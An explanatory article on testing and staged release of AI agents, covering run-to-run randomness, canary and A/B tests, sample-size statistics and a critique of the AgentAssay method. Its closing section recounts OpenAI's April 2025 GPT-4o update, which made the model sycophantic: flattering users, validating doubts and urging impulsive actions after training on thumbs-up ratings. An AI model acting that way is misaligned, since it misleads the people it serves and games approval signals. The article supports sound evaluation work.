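# Testing and Staged Release of AI Agents That Behave Randomly and Whose Tools Change

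## How agents work and how software is released in stages

An AI agent consists of a language model, its instructions, its tools and the program that runs it. The model works on a task by calling tools in a loop. A tool is any function the model can call by writing a request, such as looking up a customer, querying a database or sending an email. Companies use agents to answer customers, write code and analyse data. Engineers normally test a new version of any software on prepared cases, then release it to a small share of users before everyone else, and withdraw it if problems appear. This practice, called staged release, developed around programs that return the same output for the same input, and it depends on users getting the same system that was tested. Neither condition is safe to assume for agents, because the same request can lead to different actions on different runs, and the model,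 instructions and tools all change over time, often under the control of different organisations.

### One request, step by step

Suppose a customer tells a bank's support agent that their card is lost and asks for a new one. The harness (the program around the model) assembles the context, a single text containing the bank's instructions to the model (the prompt), the customer's message, descriptions of the available tools and perhaps the bank's card policy. The model continues that text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its output might be a request to look up the customer's cards. The harness runs the lookup, adds the result to the context and calls the model again. The model might then output a request to block the lost card, then one to check the postal address, then one to order the replacement. The loop stops when the model outputs a message to the customer and no tool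 call. The full record of reasoning, tool calls, results and replies is called the run's trajectory.

Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, write one round of this loop as

$$\text{state} \to \text{text} \to \text{action} \to \text{result} \to \text{new state}$$

An agent's state covers the goal, the conversation, retrieved documents, the tools and the outside world. In each round, the model generates text, the harness extracts an action from it, and the action returns a result. Whatever happens in one round becomes input to the next, and this feedback is the part of the process that matters most for testing.

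Six parts of this setup can change independently. The model's provider can replace the model or move it to other hardware. The bank can reword the prompt, and the team behind the card system can rename a parameter of the ordering tool. An update to the harness can change how much of the conversation stays in the context. The outside data (addresses, balances, the card policy) changes throughout the day without any release.

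Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* explains that developers expose data through MCP servers, and AI applications connect to those servers as clients. On request, a server returns a definition of each tool, with a name, usually a plain-language description, and a schema for the inputs. These definitions normally go into the model's context, so rewording a description in effect edits the prompt.

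The Model Context Protocol specification lets the list of tools change over time and differ with the caller's permissions. A tester with an administrator's login may therefore test different tools from those a customer's session gets. The specification recommends but does not require that servers notify clients when the list changes. In the version released in July (Model Context Protocol, 2026), servers keep no protocol-level session, any request can go to any copy of a server, and clients can store the tool list for a period the server sets. The project counts close to half a billion downloads a month of its main software kits, so companies' agents commonly depend on tools that other companies edit on their own schedules.

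### Why the same request gives different runs

Some of the variation is deliberate. For each next token the model computes a score for every entry in its vocabulary, and a decoder converts the scores into probabilities and draws one entry at random. A setting called temperature, $T$, controls how adventurous the draw is:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

where $z_i$ is the score of token $i$. In a toy example from Hydari and Iqbal with four candidate tokens, the leading candidate has a probability of 0.87 at $T = 0.5$, 0.64 at $T = 1$ and 0.45 at $T = 2$.

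Outputs still vary when the temperature is set to zero, even though the decoder then, by convention, always takes the highest-scoring token instead of drawing one at random. Computers store fractions with limited precision, and rounding makes a sum depend on the order of addition. For example, $(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20}$ gives 0, but $0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20})$ gives 0.1. A server processes many customers' requests together in a batch, and the fastest way to divide up the additions depends on the size of the batch. The scores for one customer's request therefore shift very slightly with how busy the server is. If the top two tokens are nearly tied, this shift can change which one the decoder picks.

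For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), engineers at the AI company Thinking Machines sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to one model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". When the engineers rewrote the low-level routines so that the order of addition no longer depended on the batch, all 1,000 answers came out identical. The fix slows inference. In a separate trial on a smaller model, the same work took 42 seconds, compared with 26 seconds on the standard software.

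Hardware has a similar effect. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran models at temperature zero on twelve combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size. The accuracy of one small reasoning model on AIME'24, a mathematics competition, had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the twelve. That figure overstates the effect, because the competition has only 30 problems and each is worth more than three points. On a set of 500 problems, the standard deviation was about 1 point. With higher-precision arithmetic, the variation almost disappeared. Yuan and colleagues attribute the changing order of addition to the unpredictable scheduling of parallel computations. Thinking Machines attributes it to batch size instead, arguing that a GPU repeating the same multiplication 1,000 times returns the same result to the last bit. The dispute matters little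 to a bank that rents its model over the internet, because the bank controls neither the scheduling nor the batch size.

Even if the model were repeatable, the agent would not be, because its tools can return different results on each run. When the lost-card request is run a second time, the customer may have moved house, the card system may time out, or a fraud check may have frozen the account. To replay a run exactly, a tester has to record the tool results and feed them back to the agent.

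### How one early difference spreads

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, traced this process in coding agents. In one case, they gave an agent the same bug report twice at temperature zero. The model's reasoning was identical for 93 tokens. At the 94th, one run continued "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other "Let me check the Django source code". The first run then searched a single file, and the second searched a whole directory. The different search results gave the two runs different contexts, which made every later step differ. The first run ended with a patch in the wrong place that broke the program, and the second fixed the bug.

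The case comes from a collection of 60,000 runs, in which twelve set-ups of model, harness and temperature each attempted 500 software problems ten times. Scores for the same set-up varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the set-up, even though nothing changed between runs. One agent at temperature zero solved between 19.8% and 25.2% of the problems. For another agent, lowering the temperature to zero only moved the point where runs typically first differed from token 5 to token 56, and it reduced the success rate from 31.4% to 20.4%. Making runs partly repeatable can therefore also lower quality.

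An average success rate doesn't show what an individual user experiences. One of these agents solved 34.4% of problems per attempt on average, but it solved 52.9% at least once in five attempts and only 15.5% on all five. The last figure matters most for a bank whose customers send the same request thousands of times.

Bjarnason and colleagues used fairly modest open models, but stronger models also vary between runs. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) ran agents based on GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B ten times on each of 200 research questions, with tools that searched a fixed set of documents. At a temperature of 0.7, the agents took 2.3 to 4.2 distinct sequences of actions per ten runs, depending on the model. Agents were right 82–87% of the time on questions where they took at most two distinct sequences, and 41–65% of the time where they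 took four or more. Much of that gap reflects the difficulty of the questions. Consistency also doesn't guarantee quality. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test on business software, one model scored 0.80 on an expense claim in one run and 0.10 in another, while a second model scored 0.10 in all three runs.

### The ordinary release path

Engineers usually build a change in a development environment, test it in staging, which is a copy of the live system, and then release it to real users in production. The early steps rely on offline evaluation, which scores a version on prepared tasks or recorded data without live users. AWS's *Implement CI/CD pipelines tailored to agentic system deployment* adapts this process for agents. Teams keep prompts, configuration and test data under version control alongside the code, and a version that falls below set thresholds for completing tasks or choosing the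 right tool does not proceed. The whole workflow first runs in staging, where testers can check that the card order appeared in the staging database.

The next stage is canarying, which Google's *Canarying Releases* defines as a "partial and time-limited deployment" of a change, together with an evaluation that helps engineers decide whether to release it more widely. The canary is the small share of the service that runs the new version, and the control is the rest, which still runs the old one. If the new version fails on 20% of requests and the canary takes 5% of traffic, the fault affects only 1% of all requests. That makes it easy to miss in the overall figures, so engineers have to measure the canary and the control separately. If the canary does no worse than the control, they widen the rollout in steps. Otherwise they roll back to the earlier version.

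The control has to run at the same time as the canary. Comparing this week's new version with last week's old one mixes the effect of the new version with the effects of everything else that changed in between. In Google's example, engineers who release on a Monday would be comparing the first results with weekend traffic. Agents have more confounders, since the provider may also have altered the model's hardware over the weekend. Most of these changes affect a simultaneous control as well as the canary. However, the two also share databases, which can make the comparison misleading. If the canary agent blocks a card and the customer's next message reaches the control, the control starts from a state that the new version created. Keeping each conversation on one version reduces this problem.

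Rollback can only partly undo an agent's release. The bank can restore an old prompt in minutes, but it can restore an old model only while the provider still serves it, and it cannot restore a tool that belongs to someone else. Rollback also cannot recall cards that are already in the post. AWS advises teams to trigger a rollback on purpose before they need one, because an untested procedure may not work.

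### Shadow runs and A/B tests

In a shadow run, the new version receives a copy of live requests while the old version serves the users, and engineers discard the new version's output. Google calls this "traffic teeing". It tests the new version on real traffic without risk to users if the program only reads data, but an agent with working tools can still take actions that affect them. If both versions order a card for a customer, the customer gets two, even though engineers discard the shadow agent's reply. Google similarly warns that artificial traffic on a billing system might cause it to start charging real customers.

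Engineers can disable every tool that changes something, but then the shadow run is informative only up to the first call to such a tool. They can instead use simulated tools, but these may return different answers from the real ones. Conversations are also hard to shadow because the customer replies only to the live agent. If the live agent asks for an address while the shadow agent asks whether the card was stolen, the customer's next message doesn't answer the shadow agent's question, and the rest of the run no longer shows how a real conversation with the shadow agent would have gone.

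An A/B test assigns users at random to two versions and compares outcomes. Canarying uses similar machinery, and Google describes it as effectively the same process, but the purposes differ. Engineers run a canary to catch damage early, so they keep it small and short and watch for obvious failures. They run an A/B test to learn which version serves people better, for example by comparing how many lost-card conversations end without a call to a human, so both groups need enough users to tell which is better.

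| Environment | What it can reveal about an agent | What it cannot reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Development | Broken tool calls; success rates on prepared tasks over repeated runs | Behaviour with real users, live data or the production tools |
| Staging | Whether the whole workflow holds together, including records written and recovery from timeouts | The real mix of requests; faults that depend on live data, permissions or server load |
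| Production, shadow run | First responses to real requests; choice of read-only tools | Consequences of actions; how users answer the new version |
| Production, canary | Real actions, real tool results and users' reactions, against a simultaneous control | Rare failures and small differences in quality; harm that appears after the canary ends |
| Production, full release | Rare failures and slow effects | What the old version would have done in the same period |

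### Judging a run when many answers are acceptable

At every stage of this path, a person or a program has to judge whether a run was good. For ordinary software, the tester can often write down the expected output in advance. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026), in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, argue that an agent's correctness is "distributional rather than point-valued", meaning that one query has many acceptable responses, and which ones are acceptable depends on the context and on who is asking. The support agent may block the card before or after checking the address, and may word its reply in many ways. It must not send the card to an old address, or tell the customer that a card is on its way when no order exists. A test has to accept the harmless variation and still catch these two failures.

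Exact text comparison does not work here, and looser comparison makes errors that are harder to notice. Mehta's grader accepted an answer if it contained the reference answer or was contained in it. It marked "Pasek and Paul" wrong because the reference had "Pasek & Paul". Of 52 answers to hard questions that the agent gave consistently but the grader marked wrong, about 30% were correct. Checking the final state of the database avoids the wording problem and suits the card order well, but it misses an agent that reached the right state through another customer's records. Huo and colleagues stress that many failures are visible only in the trajectory. A person or a second language model can read trajectories, but their verdicts are slower or less certain.

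Agents also behave randomly, so a test can pass in one run and fail in the next with no change to the agent. A release criterion therefore has to be a pass rate over repeated runs, and detecting a smaller decline takes more runs. Agents are hard to evaluate in the live stages too. In Google's example of a web service, the best canary metrics are response codes and response times. But an agent can mail a card to the wrong address and return the same success code, just as quickly, as if the address were right. A canary for an agent therefore needs a grader that scores live trajectories, and the grader's mistakes directly affect the decision to widen the rollout or roll back.

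## AgentAssay and the number of runs needed to detect a regression

Suppose the bank's support agent handled 90 of 100 lost-card requests correctly last month, and a version with a reworded prompt handles 84 of 100. The new version may be worse, but two versions of equal quality would show a gap at least this large, in this direction, more than one time in ten. A release test for an agent has to distinguish a regression (a fall in quality caused by a change) from chance variation between runs. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) sets out a full statistical procedure for this and was released with open-source software of the same name. Most of the statistics are standard, and any team that releases agents can use them. The large savings Bhardwaj claims for the software have much weaker support.

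### Pass, fail or inconclusive

The quantity of interest is the underlying pass rate, meaning the share of runs that would succeed if a tester could repeat the task for ever. Testers can only estimate it, so Bhardwaj puts a 95% confidence interval around the observed rate. The method behind such an interval captures the true rate in about 95% of repeated experiments. If $k$ of $n$ runs pass, the two ends of the version used here (the Wilson interval) are

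$$\frac{k + 1.92 \pm 1.96\sqrt{k(n-k)/n + 0.96}}{n + 3.84}$$

The team also sets a threshold, say 85%. The verdict is pass if the whole interval lies at or above the threshold and fail if the whole interval lies below it. If the interval straddles the threshold, the verdict is inconclusive and the team needs more runs.

With 45 passes in 50 runs, the observed rate is 90% but the interval is 79% to 96%, so the verdict is inconclusive. At the same rate, 100 runs give an interval of 83% to 94%, which is still inconclusive. With 200 runs, the lower end is just above 85%, so the version passes. Even 20 passes in 20 runs are not enough, because the interval is 84% to 100%.

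Bhardwaj proposes a release gate that approves the new version if it passes, blocks it if it fails, and refers it to a person if the result is inconclusive. The gate also refers a version to a person if the tests exercised too little of the agent, for example too few of its tools.

### How many runs a comparison takes

A regression test checks whether an agent has become worse. It usually takes more runs than a threshold test, which checks whether the agent is good enough. Suppose the bank wants to detect a fall in the agent's success rate from 90% to 80%. It uses a one-sided test, which checks only for a fall, and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm. It also wants 90% power, meaning a 90% chance of detecting the fall if it is real.

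If the bank runs each version $n$ times, the observed difference between the two pass rates scatters around the true difference with standard deviation

$$\sqrt{\frac{p_b(1-p_b)+p_c(1-p_c)}{n}}$$

where $p_b$ is the true rate of the old version (the baseline) and $p_c$ that of the new one (the candidate). To hold false alarms at 5%, the bank declares a regression only when the observed fall exceeds 1.645 standard deviations. To detect a true fall of size $\delta$ nine times in ten, $\delta$ has to lie another 1.282 standard deviations beyond that line. Setting $\delta$ equal to the sum and solving for $n$ gives

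$$n = \frac{(1.645+1.282)^2\,[p_b(1-p_b)+p_c(1-p_c)]}{\delta^2} = \frac{8.57\times(0.09+0.16)}{0.01} \approx 214$$

So the bank needs about 214 runs of each version. It needs fewer if it already knows the baseline rate, either from thousands of earlier runs or because 90% is simply a requirement that it has set. Then only the new version's rate is uncertain:

$$n = \left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{0.9\times 0.1}+1.282\sqrt{0.8\times 0.2}}{0.1}\right)^2 \approx 101$$

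Bhardwaj gives about 100 runs for detecting a 10-point fall in one place and 109 in another. Both figures apply when the baseline is known. The formula cited for the 109 gives 190, and the same report's formula for comparing two versions gives the 214 above. At $5 to $15 for a complex agent run, Bhardwaj puts one check of 50 scenarios at $25,000 to $75,000, assuming 100 runs per scenario. With 214 runs of each version per scenario, the same check costs $107,000 to $321,000, or half that if the bank has stored enough runs of the old version.

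Smaller regressions cost far more, because halving the fall roughly quadruples the runs:

| Fall in pass rate | Runs against a known baseline | Runs of each version when both rates are uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| 90% to 70% | about 29 | about 64 |
| 90% to 80% | about 101 | about 214 |
| 90% to 85% | about 362 | about 745 |
| 90% to 87% | about 950 | about 1,930 |

The fall in the last row is about as large as one in Claude Code's performance that Anthropic's tests missed in spring 2026. For routine checks, Bhardwaj recommends a cap of 30 runs per scenario and calls this adequate for falls of 15 points or more. By the formula above, 30 runs of each version would detect a fall from 90% to 75% a little under half the time. Even if the baseline rate were already known, 30 runs of the new version would miss the fall at least one time in five.

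Testing many scenarios raises the number of runs again. If nothing has changed and the bank tests 50 scenarios with a 5% false-alarm rate each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 92%. Bhardwaj applies a standard remedy, the Holm–Bonferroni correction, to the scenarios' p-values. A p-value is the probability of a fall at least as large as the observed one if the versions were equally good. The smallest of the 50 p-values must be below 0.05/50, or 0.001, for the fall in that scenario to count as a regression. To detect a 10-point fall in a single scenario at that threshold, the bank needs about 478 runs of each version instead of 214.

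Bhardwaj's definition of the verdict for a comparison also has a pitfall. A new version fails only if the fall is statistically significant and the observed fall is at least as large as a chosen margin, here 10 points. The margin keeps a trivial fall from blocking a release merely because the team ran enough tests to detect it. A version passes if the fall is not significant and the test had enough power. Any other result is inconclusive.

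Now suppose the true fall is exactly 10 points. The observed falls scatter evenly around 10, so half of them are below the margin. With 214 runs of each version, the verdict is fail about 50% of the time, inconclusive about 40% and pass about 10%. A theorem in the report guarantees a fail at least 90% of the time, but only for the significance test without the margin. The full rule reaches 90% only when the true fall is nearly 15 points. A team that wants to block 10-point falls should therefore set the margin well below 10.

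### Stopping early

A team need not fix the number of runs in advance. The statistician Abraham Wald devised a test in the 1940s that keeps a running score and stops when the score crosses a limit. After each run, the tester adds the logarithm of how much likelier the result is if the agent's pass rate is 80% than if it is 90%:

$$\text{failure: } \ln\frac{0.20}{0.10} = +0.693 \qquad\qquad \text{success: } \ln\frac{0.80}{0.90} = -0.118$$

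With the same error rates as before, the upper limit is $\ln(0.90/0.05) = 2.89$ and the lower limit is $\ln(0.10/0.95) = -2.25$. The tester declares a regression if the running total rises above the upper limit and passes the version if it falls below the lower one. If the first five runs all fail, the test ends with a regression, because the total is 2.77 after four failures and 3.47 after five. If the first 20 runs all succeed, the total reaches −2.36 and the version passes. In a mixed sequence, one failure cancels almost six successes.

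On average, the test takes about 54 runs whether the true rate is 90% or 80%, roughly half of the 101 that a fixed test against a known baseline needs. (Bhardwaj gives 52 and 34, but the 34 does not follow from the formula in the report.) The test takes longest when the true rate is between those two values. At about 85.5% it averages 80 runs, and a pass and a fail are nearly equally likely. A pass favours 90% over 80%, but it doesn't establish that the rate is above 85%.

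Wald's limits allow for a check after every run, but an ordinary significance test does not, so engineers who watch results come in can easily misuse one. Each check gives random variation another chance to cross the significance threshold, and the engineer stops at the first crossing. *Bayes with No Shame* (2026) reports a simulation of this with a fair coin. An ordinary 5% test for unfairness, applied after 10, 20, 50, 100 and 200 tosses, gave a false alarm in 16.5% of 10,000 trials, compared with 3.1% for a test designed to remain valid at any stopping point. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) reports the same pattern in simulated surveys checked after every ten respondents. False alarms rose severely with ordinary p-values and stayed below 5% with "anytime-valid" ones.

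The inconclusive verdict makes this mistake tempting. An engineer who gets one at 50 runs might extend to 100 and then to 200, computing an ordinary 95% interval each time. Bhardwaj's release gate has a related flaw because it stops each scenario by Wald's rule and then applies the ordinary regression verdict, whose error rate assumes a fixed number of runs.

Rerunning failed checks lets more regressions through. If a team allows up to three attempts and accepts any pass, a regression that each attempt would detect 90% of the time gets through 27% of the time.

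### Tasks differ, and an average hides it

All of this treats the agent as having one pass rate. In practice the rate differs from task to task, and two agents with the same average can be very different to work with. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, introduced a measure that separates them. Their benchmark puts an agent in conversation with a simulated customer, gives it tools and a company policy, and checks the database at the end. The measure, pass^k (read "pass hat k"), is the chance that all of $k$ runs of a task succeed, averaged over tasks. If task $i$ succeeded in $c_i$ of $n$ runs and there are $T$ tasks, the estimate is

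$$\text{pass}^k = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\binom{c_i}{k}\bigg/\binom{n}{k}$$

An agent that succeeds 90% of the time on every task has a pass^8, the chance of succeeding on all eight runs of a task, of $0.9^8$, or 43%. If an agent instead always succeeds on nine tasks in ten and always fails on the tenth, its average success rate is still 90%, but its pass^8 is 90% too. In 2024, GPT-4o succeeded on about 61% of the retail tasks in τ-bench in a single run, and its pass^8 was under 25%.

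Current models still show the gap. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, ran each of 507 business tasks, such as refunds, insurance claims and requests for access to internal software, 20 times. A run passed only if the database ended in the right state with no extra changes. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had the highest average, 66.5%, but it succeeded on all 20 runs for only 47.5% of tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and the open-weight model Kimi-K3 had almost the same average, 58.3% and 57.4%. Astra succeeded every time on 46.9% of the tasks, and Kimi-K3 on 17.6%. For a bank this difference is large. Astra mostly fails on the same tasks each time, so testers can find those tasks and route them to staff. Kimi-K3's failures are spread over many tasks that it usually gets right. (The simulated customer's wording also varied between runs, so some of the inconsistency is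 a response to different messages.)

*A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) found that the variation was concentrated in a few tasks. The median task's score barely moved over five runs, but only 12 of the 24 tasks that passed at least once passed every time. The average across all tasks hardly changed, because increases on some tasks offset decreases on others.

These differences also limit what repeated runs can prove. If the bank runs the lost-card request 200 times, it learns a great deal about lost cards and almost nothing about disputed payments. For $T$ tasks with $r$ runs each, the variance of the overall pass rate is

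$$\frac{1}{T}\left(\text{variance of } p_i \text{ between tasks} + \frac{\text{average of } p_i(1-p_i)}{r}\right)$$

where $p_i$ is the pass rate on task $i$. More runs per task shrink only the part that is divided by $r$. The differences between tasks shrink only with more tasks. Li and colleagues therefore computed their margins of error by resampling whole tasks, with all 20 runs of a task kept together. For Claude Opus 5 the standard error came to 1.9 percentage points. If its 10,140 runs had been independent, the figure would have been about 0.5. In terms of precision, those 10,140 runs were worth about 610 independent ones.

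Repeats are more useful for the narrower question of whether a new version does worse than the old one on the same tasks. Comparing the versions task by task largely removes the effect of each task's difficulty. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) recommends the Wilcoxon signed-rank test for this comparison. The tester takes the change in the number of successes on each task, ranks the changes by size, and compares the total rank of the improvements with that of the declines. The test can detect a consistent drop from three successes to two across many tasks, even if no task goes from always working to never working. The result applies only to the kinds of task in the suite.

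### Mutation and metamorphic tests

Repeated runs can't reveal a fault that none of the test tasks exercises. Huo and colleagues note that developers have no widely accepted standard for when an agent's tests are sufficient, so they judge this project by project. Mutation testing, an old technique from ordinary software, offers a partial check. The tester deliberately introduces faults into the program and sees whether the tests detect them.

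Bhardwaj adapts this to agents with twelve kinds of mutation. Four alter the prompt, for example by replacing a word with a synonym or deleting an instruction. Three alter the tools, by removing one, reordering them or adding misleading text to a description. Two replace the model with a similar or weaker one, and three cut, pad or reorder the context. For the bank, a good mutation would delete the instruction to confirm the customer's address before ordering a card. If the altered agent still passes every test, the suite probably has no test in which the customer has moved house.

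The score is the share of altered agents that the suite detects, leaving out those that behave exactly like the original. Nobody can establish exact equivalence for an agent, so Bhardwaj presumes it when repeated runs show no significant difference. This can inflate a weak suite's score, because an alteration that the tests are too weak to detect may be left out of the calculation instead of lowering the score, as Bhardwaj acknowledges. Calculating the score also takes many runs: testing 12 altered agents on 50 scenarios, with 214 runs per scenario for each agent, takes 128,400 runs.

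Metamorphic tests are for cases with no known correct answer. The tester changes the input in a way that should have a predictable effect, then compares the two results. For example, listing the bank's tools in a different order should not change the address the card is sent to, and reordering retrieved documents should not change the facts in an answer. Because an agent's results vary even when the input stays the same, a single mismatch proves little, so Bhardwaj compares how often the old and new versions break the rule. The rule must also suit the task. One of Bhardwaj's rules is that applying an agent twice should give the same result as applying it once, which works for tidying code but not for ordering a card, where a second order should be noticed.

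### The experiments behind the 78% and the 86%

To cut the cost of all these runs, Bhardwaj proposes to look at more than pass or fail. A "behavioural fingerprint" turns each trajectory into 14 numbers, including how often the agent used each tool, how many steps it took, how long its output was, whether it met and recovered from errors, and what the run cost. A standard method, Hotelling's test, then compares the average fingerprints of two versions:

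$$T^2 = \frac{\mathbf d^{\top}\mathbf S^{-1}\mathbf d}{1/n_b + 1/n_c}$$

Here $\mathbf d$ is the difference between the two average fingerprints, $n_b$ and $n_c$ are the numbers of runs used to compute those averages, and $\mathbf S$ describes how much the features normally vary between runs and how they vary together. A difference in a feature counts for more if that feature usually varies little between runs.

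The experiments covered five models and three scenarios (online shopping, customer support and writing code), with 7,605 trials at a total cost of $227. The part that tested the savings used four of the models and compared several methods, each repeated 25 times on ten combinations of model and scenario:

| Method | Average runs per check | Average cost per check | Reported power |
|---|---|---|---|
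| Fixed number of runs | 100 | $0.287 | 0% |
| Wald's test | 22 | $0.064 | 0% |
| Wald's test with fingerprints | 20.3 | $0.059 | 86% |
| Full system, using recorded trajectories | 0 | $0 | 94% |

The 78% saving is the drop from 100 runs to 22. Every check with Wald's test took exactly 22 runs because every run in the experiment passed, and an unbroken string of successes always ends the test at the same point (run 20 with the limits worked out above). The experiment therefore measured the minimum number of runs the test needs to pass an agent. For an agent with a true success rate of 90%, the expected saving is closer to half.

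The comparison of 86% power for fingerprints with 0% for pass/fail testing is harder to interpret. Pass/fail testing had zero power because, as Bhardwaj explains, "no pass-rate regression occurred". The report describes no deliberate change between the versions compared using fingerprints, and power can't be calculated without a known change. If the compared runs came from the same version, the 86% would be a false-alarm rate. The report also gives the figure as 86% in the results table but 79% elsewhere in the text. Bhardwaj writes that experiments with deliberate regressions are in preparation. Those experiments could use the mutations described above and would need to include pairs of identical versions to count false alarms.

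Even a fingerprint test with excellent power would detect differences between versions, which are not necessarily harmful. If a new version of the bank's agent looks up the customer once instead of twice, its fingerprint changes even though the service improves. A version that posts cards to old addresses may use the same tools in the same order with replies of the same length, so its fingerprint would not change. Bhardwaj's proof that fingerprints need no more runs than pass/fail testing assumes that the fingerprint includes the pass rate, but the definition leaves it out.

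The test runs were also small, averaging between about 100 and 560 tokens depending on the model. Each cost less than a cent, whereas the argument for the software is based on runs that cost $5 to $15. The fixed-number method alone would need 25,000 runs for its 250 checks, over three times the trials in the whole study, so either the checks shared runs or the study counts trials differently. If they shared runs, the 25 repetitions are not independent. Bhardwaj, the sole author, also built the software and offers commercial licences for it on a page that advertises "83% less cost". None of this makes the method wrong, but the results come only from someone with a stake in the product.

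The 100% saving comes from analysing recorded trajectories instead of running the agent. This is a sensible way to find out which tools the agent has used, or whether it has ever broken a rule. But trajectories from the old version cannot show what the new version would do, so the team has to run the new version to detect a regression, as a theorem in the report confirms. The team can reuse stored runs of the old version as the baseline, which halves the number of new runs. But stored runs have the same weakness as a control from an earlier week, and to avoid it the bank has to run the old version again alongside the new one and pay for both.

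## OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025

Repeating a test enough times can keep a release decision from depending on chance, but it doesn't help a team that measures the wrong thing. OpenAI had this problem in April 2025 with an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The update did well in prepared tests and a live A/B test, but OpenAI began withdrawing it four days after the rollout started because it had made the model sycophantic, or too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. ChatGPT mostly held conversations and took few actions through tools, but the update went through the same kinds of checks that companies now use for agents.

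### Four kinds of check

OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT since May 2024. For each one, engineers took a base model, trained it on examples of ideal answers and then applied reinforcement learning. In this last step, the model writes answers to a prompt, several reward signals score each answer, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals include correctness, safety, whether users like the answer, and agreement with the Model Spec, OpenAI's written standard for how its models should behave. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers.

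OpenAI then ran offline evaluations of the finished candidate's mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness. The results generally looked good, including those on behaviour. However, no evaluation in the release process specifically tracked sycophancy. OpenAI researchers were working on related problems, such as users' emotional reliance on the model, but their work was not yet part of that process.

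Expert testers also talked to the model, in what OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks". They did not explicitly flag sycophancy. Some were more concerned about a change in tone and style, and some said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off.

The safety evaluations could block a launch. They tested mostly for direct harms that a malicious user could cause, and they covered the model's answers on high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health. OpenAI also had some tests for hallucination and deception, but used them more to track progress than to block releases. The update presumably passed the safety evaluations, because OpenAI runs them before it shows a candidate to users. Tests built around malicious users can easily miss a model that agrees too readily with an ordinary, well-meaning person.

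The last test was an A/B test with a small number of users. OpenAI compared thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers shown side by side, and usage patterns. The users seemed to like the new version, so OpenAI launched it.

### The release and the rollback

OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday 25 April. It monitored early usage, internal signals and user feedback over the next two days, and by Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, engineers changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. This reduced much of the harm quickly because they did not have to replace the model. On Monday 28 April they started a full rollback to the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable and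 avoid new faults.

About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first statement on the incident. The rollout took about a day, and the fault became clear about two days later. Staged release protects most users only if the early stages last long enough for faults to appear. If OpenAI had held the update at 5% of users over the weekend, far fewer people would have used the sycophantic model, although a smaller group might also have taken longer to produce enough complaints to reveal the fault.

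The rollback went well because OpenAI owned the model and still had the earlier version. But restoring that version did not help users who had already acted on bad advice.

### Why the A/B test gave the wrong answer

An A/B test finds out which version scores higher on the metrics that engineers choose. OpenAI's metrics all measured approval or use, and flattery can raise both. Random assignment ensured that the two groups of users were alike, so the difference in approval really did come from the update. It could not separate approval of better answers from approval of more agreeable ones:

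$$\text{observed gain in approval} = \text{gain from better answers} + \text{gain from flattery} + \text{chance}$$

A larger sample shrinks only the last term. In an invented example, users give a thumbs-up to 70% of the old version's rated answers and 72% of the new version's, and flattery accounts for the whole difference. The new version comes out ahead in about 84% of tests with 1,000 independent ratings per group, and in 99.9% of tests with 10,000. The larger test measures user approval more precisely, which makes it more likely to favor the worse model.

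The new reward signal made this problem worse. Reinforcement learning favours whatever earns a thumbs-up, whether it is better or just more agreeable, and OpenAI believes the signal probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy. The A/B test then used thumbs-up ratings again as evidence of quality, so a good score partly reflected the training to raise those ratings. The side-by-side preferences were not a fully independent check either, because a person choosing between two answers may also prefer the flattering one.

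In its first statement, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. A user can rate an answer within seconds but may need weeks to discover that a business plan the model praised was bad. A longer A/B test would help only if its metrics included such later outcomes. OpenAI said it would change how it uses feedback to give long-term satisfaction heavy weight.

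A bank that judges its support agent by customer ratings runs the same risk. If a new version waives fees that the bank's policy requires, customers will rate it highly. The bank also needs a metric that improper waivers cannot improve, such as the share of waivers that its policy allowed.

A metamorphic test could detect sycophancy. The tester asks the model to assess a business plan twice, once as the user's own work and once as a stranger's, and has a grader score how favourable each assessment is. The plan is identical, so a consistently higher score for the user's own work indicates flattery. Running the test on many plans with both the old and new versions of the model shows whether an update has made the flattery worse. The test needs no live users, so a team can run it before anyone outside the company sees the model.

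### Changes that looked good one at a time

OpenAI usually tests many small adjustments to training independently and then combines them into one model. The April update included changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have made the model sycophantic, because they weakened the influence of the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

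As a simplified example, suppose the primary signal scores a flattering answer 1.0 point below a frank one, and three proposed changes each raise the flattering answer's score by 0.4. With any one change, the flattering answer is still 0.6 points behind, and with any two it is 0.2 behind, so training continues to favour frankness. With all three, it is 0.2 points ahead, and training starts to favour flattery. An engineer who tests each change alone may see no sign of this shift.

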